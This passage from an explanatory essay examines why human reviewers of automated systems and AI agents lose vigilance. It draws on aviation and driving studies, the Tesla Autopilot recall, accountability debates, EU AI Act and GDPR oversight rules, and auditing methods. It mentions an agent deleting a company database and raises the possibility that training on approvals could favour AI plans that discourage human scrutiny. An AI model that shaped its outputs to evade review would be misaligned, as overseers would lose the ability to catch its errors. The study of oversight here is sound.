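The closest evidence from AI work is an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues in which programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results. The improvement lasted for at least the next three tasks, but every participant got feedback, so practice may account for some of it. A company could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice by planting the same tests for everyone, showing the results to a random half, and continuing to test both halves for a few weeks after the feedback stops.

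The effect of feedback also depends on which cases it covers. Feedback after every case made people less willing to report rare blast cells, but feedback on planted problems should have the opposite effect, since each test reminds the reviewer that problems occur.

### Returning manual control

Another way to restore attention is to give people the automated job back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran the best-known test of this, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants did much the same three flight-simulator tasks as in the 1993 experiments, with the monitoring task again automated, in three 30-minute sessions.

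One group took over the automated job for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only the participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. The automation ran throughout for the other participants. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before.

The schedule left only 40 minutes of automated work after the manual period, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted longer, such as until the next day. It also doesn't show why the participants improved. Doing the job by hand may have taught them what a failure looked like, reminded them that failures happen, or broken the monotony. An extra group that spent the ten minutes on a different task would have helped to separate these explanations.

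The timing of the handover seems to matter. In a later simulation, 24 pilots each flew for an hour that was busy at the beginning and end and quiet in the middle. Pilots who took back the monitoring job for ten minutes in the quiet phase caught more failures, including after the automation resumed. Pilots who took it back during the busy phases did no better than pilots who never took it back.

A review of adaptive automation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that operators often fail to notice when a system has changed mode, and that rapid switching is likely to confuse them about who is responsible for what. The system should therefore announce each handover clearly and leave enough time before the next one.

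Permanently reducing automation may also help. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people detect conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those who had been using less automation dealt with it faster, but they also had to do more of the work the rest of the time.

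Returning manual control to a developer could mean having them run the next deployment by hand or fix a bug without the agent. This would probably improve their knowledge of the system more than their attention to prompts, since they would practise writing commands rather than judging the agent's.

### Monitoring drivers

Cars are the largest test of automatic attention monitoring. In a partly automated car, software steers and maintains the distance from other vehicles, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The car can't wait for the driver to approve each movement, so carmakers try to detect whether the driver is watching.

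The older method measures torque, the slight turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a needless reminder. A driver who isn't paying attention can also defeat the sensor by hanging an object on the wheel, a trick that *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) describes. A camera facing the driver is harder to defeat because it tracks the head and eyes, and it can detect someone looking down at a phone with one hand on the wheel.

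When the system detects that the driver is inattentive, it typically shows a visual reminder, then adds a sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, it may slow the car down. Some systems also lock the driver out of the automation for a time. A lock-out penalizes drivers for ignoring reminders, but the car must first safely hand control to someone who has just shown signs of not being ready to drive.

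In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems. The criteria included how well the systems monitored drivers, how quickly their reminders escalated, and whether they locked out drivers who ignored the reminders. The institute rated 11 systems poor and only one, from Lexus, acceptable.

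Drivers can also learn to satisfy the reminders without paying more attention. In another IIHS study, published that September, 14 people each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. After the first week, reminders escalated 64% less often, but around the time of a reminder, the drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They seem to have learned when to nudge the wheel, much as a reviewer learns where to click. With only 14 drivers and one car model, the study can't show how common this is.

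### The Tesla recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

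By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. That would usually be long enough to brake or steer, so inattention explains these crashes much better than it explains the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database.

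On the same day, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had gone far enough. Some Teslas had crashed after receiving the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. A safeguard that drivers can switch off is likely to protect inattentive drivers least. Crashes after the update don't show that it failed, since it might have prevented others. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update, on similar roads.

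### Eyes on the road

A driver can look at a hazard and still not react. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then headed towards a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag without braking. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

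These drivers probably expected the car to deal with the hazard. An eye-tracking camera would have classified them as attentive, and a louder reminder to watch the road would have been redundant because they were already watching it. Drivers may also overestimate cars that monitor their attention. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users, even though Super Cruise used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road.

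Some errors may also come too suddenly for a driver to correct, even one who is watching and understands the system. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. The agency set out to assess, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

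Carmakers have to rely on tracking drivers' gaze and hands because they can't test customers by putting a stationary lorry in front of them. A company that uses AI agents can safely test a developer by showing them a dangerous command that will never run. The developer's response would show whether they recognised the danger and refused, while a camera could show only that they looked at the prompt.

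## Who is responsible for keeping human oversight effective

When an automated system does harm that its reviewer could have stopped, people disagree about who is at fault. Some would blame the reviewer, whose job was to stay alert. Others would blame the developer and the employer, because they decide how many cases the reviewer sees, how fast and on what screen. Still others would blame whoever relied on human review without evidence that it worked. These views lead to different remedies: disciplining the reviewer, redesigning the job, or not using the system.

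### The reviewer's duty

Aviation has long placed responsibility on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) quotes a US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. The pilot, who will answer for a crash, therefore has both a reason and the authority to refuse to take off. A doctor who has to sign a denial of treatment has a similar reason to resist a manager who is rushing the decision.

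Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of software that assesses welfare claims. The difficult cases include income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, and hardship that nobody has documented. A caseworker who has met the applicant may know that an employer reported the wages late. Designers can't list every such fact in advance, so if caseworkers don't act on what they know, probably nobody will.

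Holding people responsible can also deter carelessness. The Uber operator in Tempe chose to stream a television show, and the dullness of watching a road is not enough to excuse her. But deterrence works only on choices, and habituation is involuntary. Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

It would be fair to hold individual reviewers responsible for their decisions. They shouldn't sign a file they haven't opened, and they should tell a manager when cases arrive too fast to read. Telling a manager helps only if the manager listens. In Poland, employment advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

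### The duty of developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that responsibility for overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users. Products come with instructions to double-check the output but give users few ways to do it. The paper proposes that developers build support for careful review into the agent. It also proposes that employers provide training, breaks and shifts, and drop productivity targets that reward people for approving more.

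Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issue debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. Telling those employees to concentrate would have conflicted with the targets their managers measured them against.

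Developers may have a further reason to care about tired reviewers, because many AI models learn partly from human feedback. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training could favour plans that discourage scrutiny and make later reviews worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Developers could check for it by having independent experts judge a sample of approved plans before using the approvals in training.

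One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have moved from approving steps to interrupting the agent. A stronger reply is Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

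According to the paper, better explanations and logs help, but no interface can fully make up for exhausting sessions or a reviewer who lacks the expertise for the job. This answers another objection, that such improvements would be enough.

Many of the proposed remedies have little evidence behind them, which weakens this position. Scheduled breaks didn't improve detection in baggage screening, and experiments with questions that force people to think have had mixed results. An employer could adopt every recommendation in the paper and still not know whether its reviewers catch dangerous actions.

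### When nobody can show that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who checks each decision. Vendors and agencies can then avoid answering for the harm these algorithms cause.

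Green would shift the burden of proof from critics to agencies. At present, critics often have to show, after people have been hurt, that human oversight failed. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and produce empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

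Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. Caseworkers review them all and change 300 decisions, correcting 120 errors but overturning 180 decisions that were right. Errors rise from 500 to 560, even though the caseworkers had the power to intervene and used it. A report that mentioned only the 300 changes would make the oversight look active but leave out the increase in errors.

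Counting errors alone may be unfair to the caseworkers, since wrongly refusing someone rent money is usually worse than wrongly granting it. If most of their 120 corrections restored benefits and most of their 180 mistakes wrongly granted them, the review may have been worthwhile. The agency would need to decide beforehand how to weigh the two kinds of error.

Demanding evidence can also unfairly favour the existing system. The caseworkers who decided claims before the algorithm may never have had to prove their accuracy, and they may have been less accurate than the algorithm. Green's test makes most sense if the agency compares the algorithm alone, people alone, and the two together.

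Such a comparison may show that the system performs better without a reviewer. In the kidney-diagnosis trial, GPT-5 alone did better than the participants who saw its suggestions. People may still want a doctor involved, for example so that a patient has someone to question, but an agency that keeps a reviewer for that reason shouldn't also count the reviewer as protection against errors.

### How operators absorb the blame

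Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them by staying full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

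Safety certification can have the same effect. Under the US standards that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This remains true if the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, even if people generally handle sudden handovers badly. An approval prompt can shift blame in a similar way. When an agent asks to delete something and the user clicks "Yes", the log records that a person authorised the deletion.

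Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests the press did so partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's article is about public perceptions more than legal liability, and it covers too few cases to show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

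The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She did have some control, but Uber had left her alone in the car and rarely checked the recordings. Her guilt doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, because an operator's negligence and a company's bad design can both contribute to the same death.

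### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the job must, as appropriate, be able to:

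- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Of these requirements, the one about automation bias comes closest to addressing attention drift, but it is weak because being aware of a bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Training didn't fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The power to stop a system is more concrete, but reviewers still have to notice a problem before they can use it.

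Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The log can show that two people responded, but not that either of them compared the faces.

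The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings could lead to someone's arrest.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The support requirement comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want, because an employer who gives reviewers an impossible workload has arguably failed to support them. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

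None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. According to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also softens a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

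The delay gives regulators time to settle what "effectively" means in Article 14. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining a clear standard for effective oversight is an unsolved challenge, and testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

### Data-protection law and official guidance

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with certain exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on each decision.

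Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines didn't apply to Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and would have had trouble meeting that standard.

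In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The rule on automated decisions may still apply even if a person at the lender nominally makes the final choice.

This test concerns whether the reviewer takes a real part in the decision, so a reviewer who reads every file carefully but agrees with every wrong answer could still pass.

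The EDPS sets a higher standard in its 2025 guidance, which defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. It recommends regular external audits that also check how much reviewers rely on the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like Claude Code's approval rate, that figure doesn't measure whether the officers were right to agree. The guidance doesn't interpret the law, so an organisation that ignores it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

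Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to define significant checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. These checkpoints are close to required override points. However, the framework is voluntary, so it can't compel anyone to prove that the approvals catch problems.

| Law or guidance | Must a person be present? | Must they be able to intervene? | Must anyone prove that problems are caught? |
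|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, and two people for some biometric matches | Yes | Oversight must be possible "effectively", but the article sets no test |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Yes, reviewers need authority | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is not to count as solely automated | Yes | No |
| EDPS guidance | Yes | Yes | Recommends audits, but isn't binding |
| Singapore's framework | At significant checkpoints, but voluntary | Yes, by approving or refusing, but voluntary | No binding requirement |

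### What an auditor could ask for

An organisation can easily produce paperwork showing that somebody was in charge. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An auditor could ask for better evidence of each part of the oversight.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
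| A person reviews the decisions | An organisational chart | Staffing and case records that show enough time to read each file |
| The reviewer can intervene | A policy that allows overrides | A live test of the stop button, and records of how managers responded to past overrides |
| Reviewers catch problems | An approval or override rate | Hit and false-alarm rates from planted tests, and an independent check of real decisions |

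Interviews would help with the middle row. In Poland, the written rules gave advisers a power that some managers took away in practice. An auditor could ask reviewers privately when they last overrode the system and what happened to them afterwards.

Planted tests cover only the problems somebody thought to plant, so the auditor also needs to examine real cases, including those the reviewers left unchanged. In the example of the 10,000 benefit claims, suppose independent experts re-examine all 300 changed decisions and find that 120 corrected an error. They then check a random 500 of the 9,700 unchanged decisions and find 20 errors, or 4%, which suggests about 390 errors among all the unchanged decisions. The caseworkers would have caught about 120 of 510 errors, a hit rate of roughly 24%. The experts shouldn't know what the algorithm or the caseworker decided, because that might incline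 them to agree.

This estimate comes only after the people affected by the errors have lost their benefits. The EDPS makes the same objection to sampling in general, and warns that a sample can miss errors that fall mainly on one group. An auditor could reduce the second problem by sampling extra cases from groups that the system might treat badly.

Measuring reviewers can also create new crumple zones, where reviewers take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to evaluate staff. They also point out that a measure can stop being useful once people work towards it. If an employer punishes reviewers for missing planted tests, the reviewers may learn to spot the tests or start refusing almost everything.

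The auditor should first check whether reviewers with the same workload and screen miss the same problems. If most of them do, replacing one reviewer with another is unlikely to help. The employer could slow the queue or show reviewers more of the facts, then test them again. If they still catch few of the problems, the employer should stop counting review as a safeguard and decide whether the system is safe enough to use without it.
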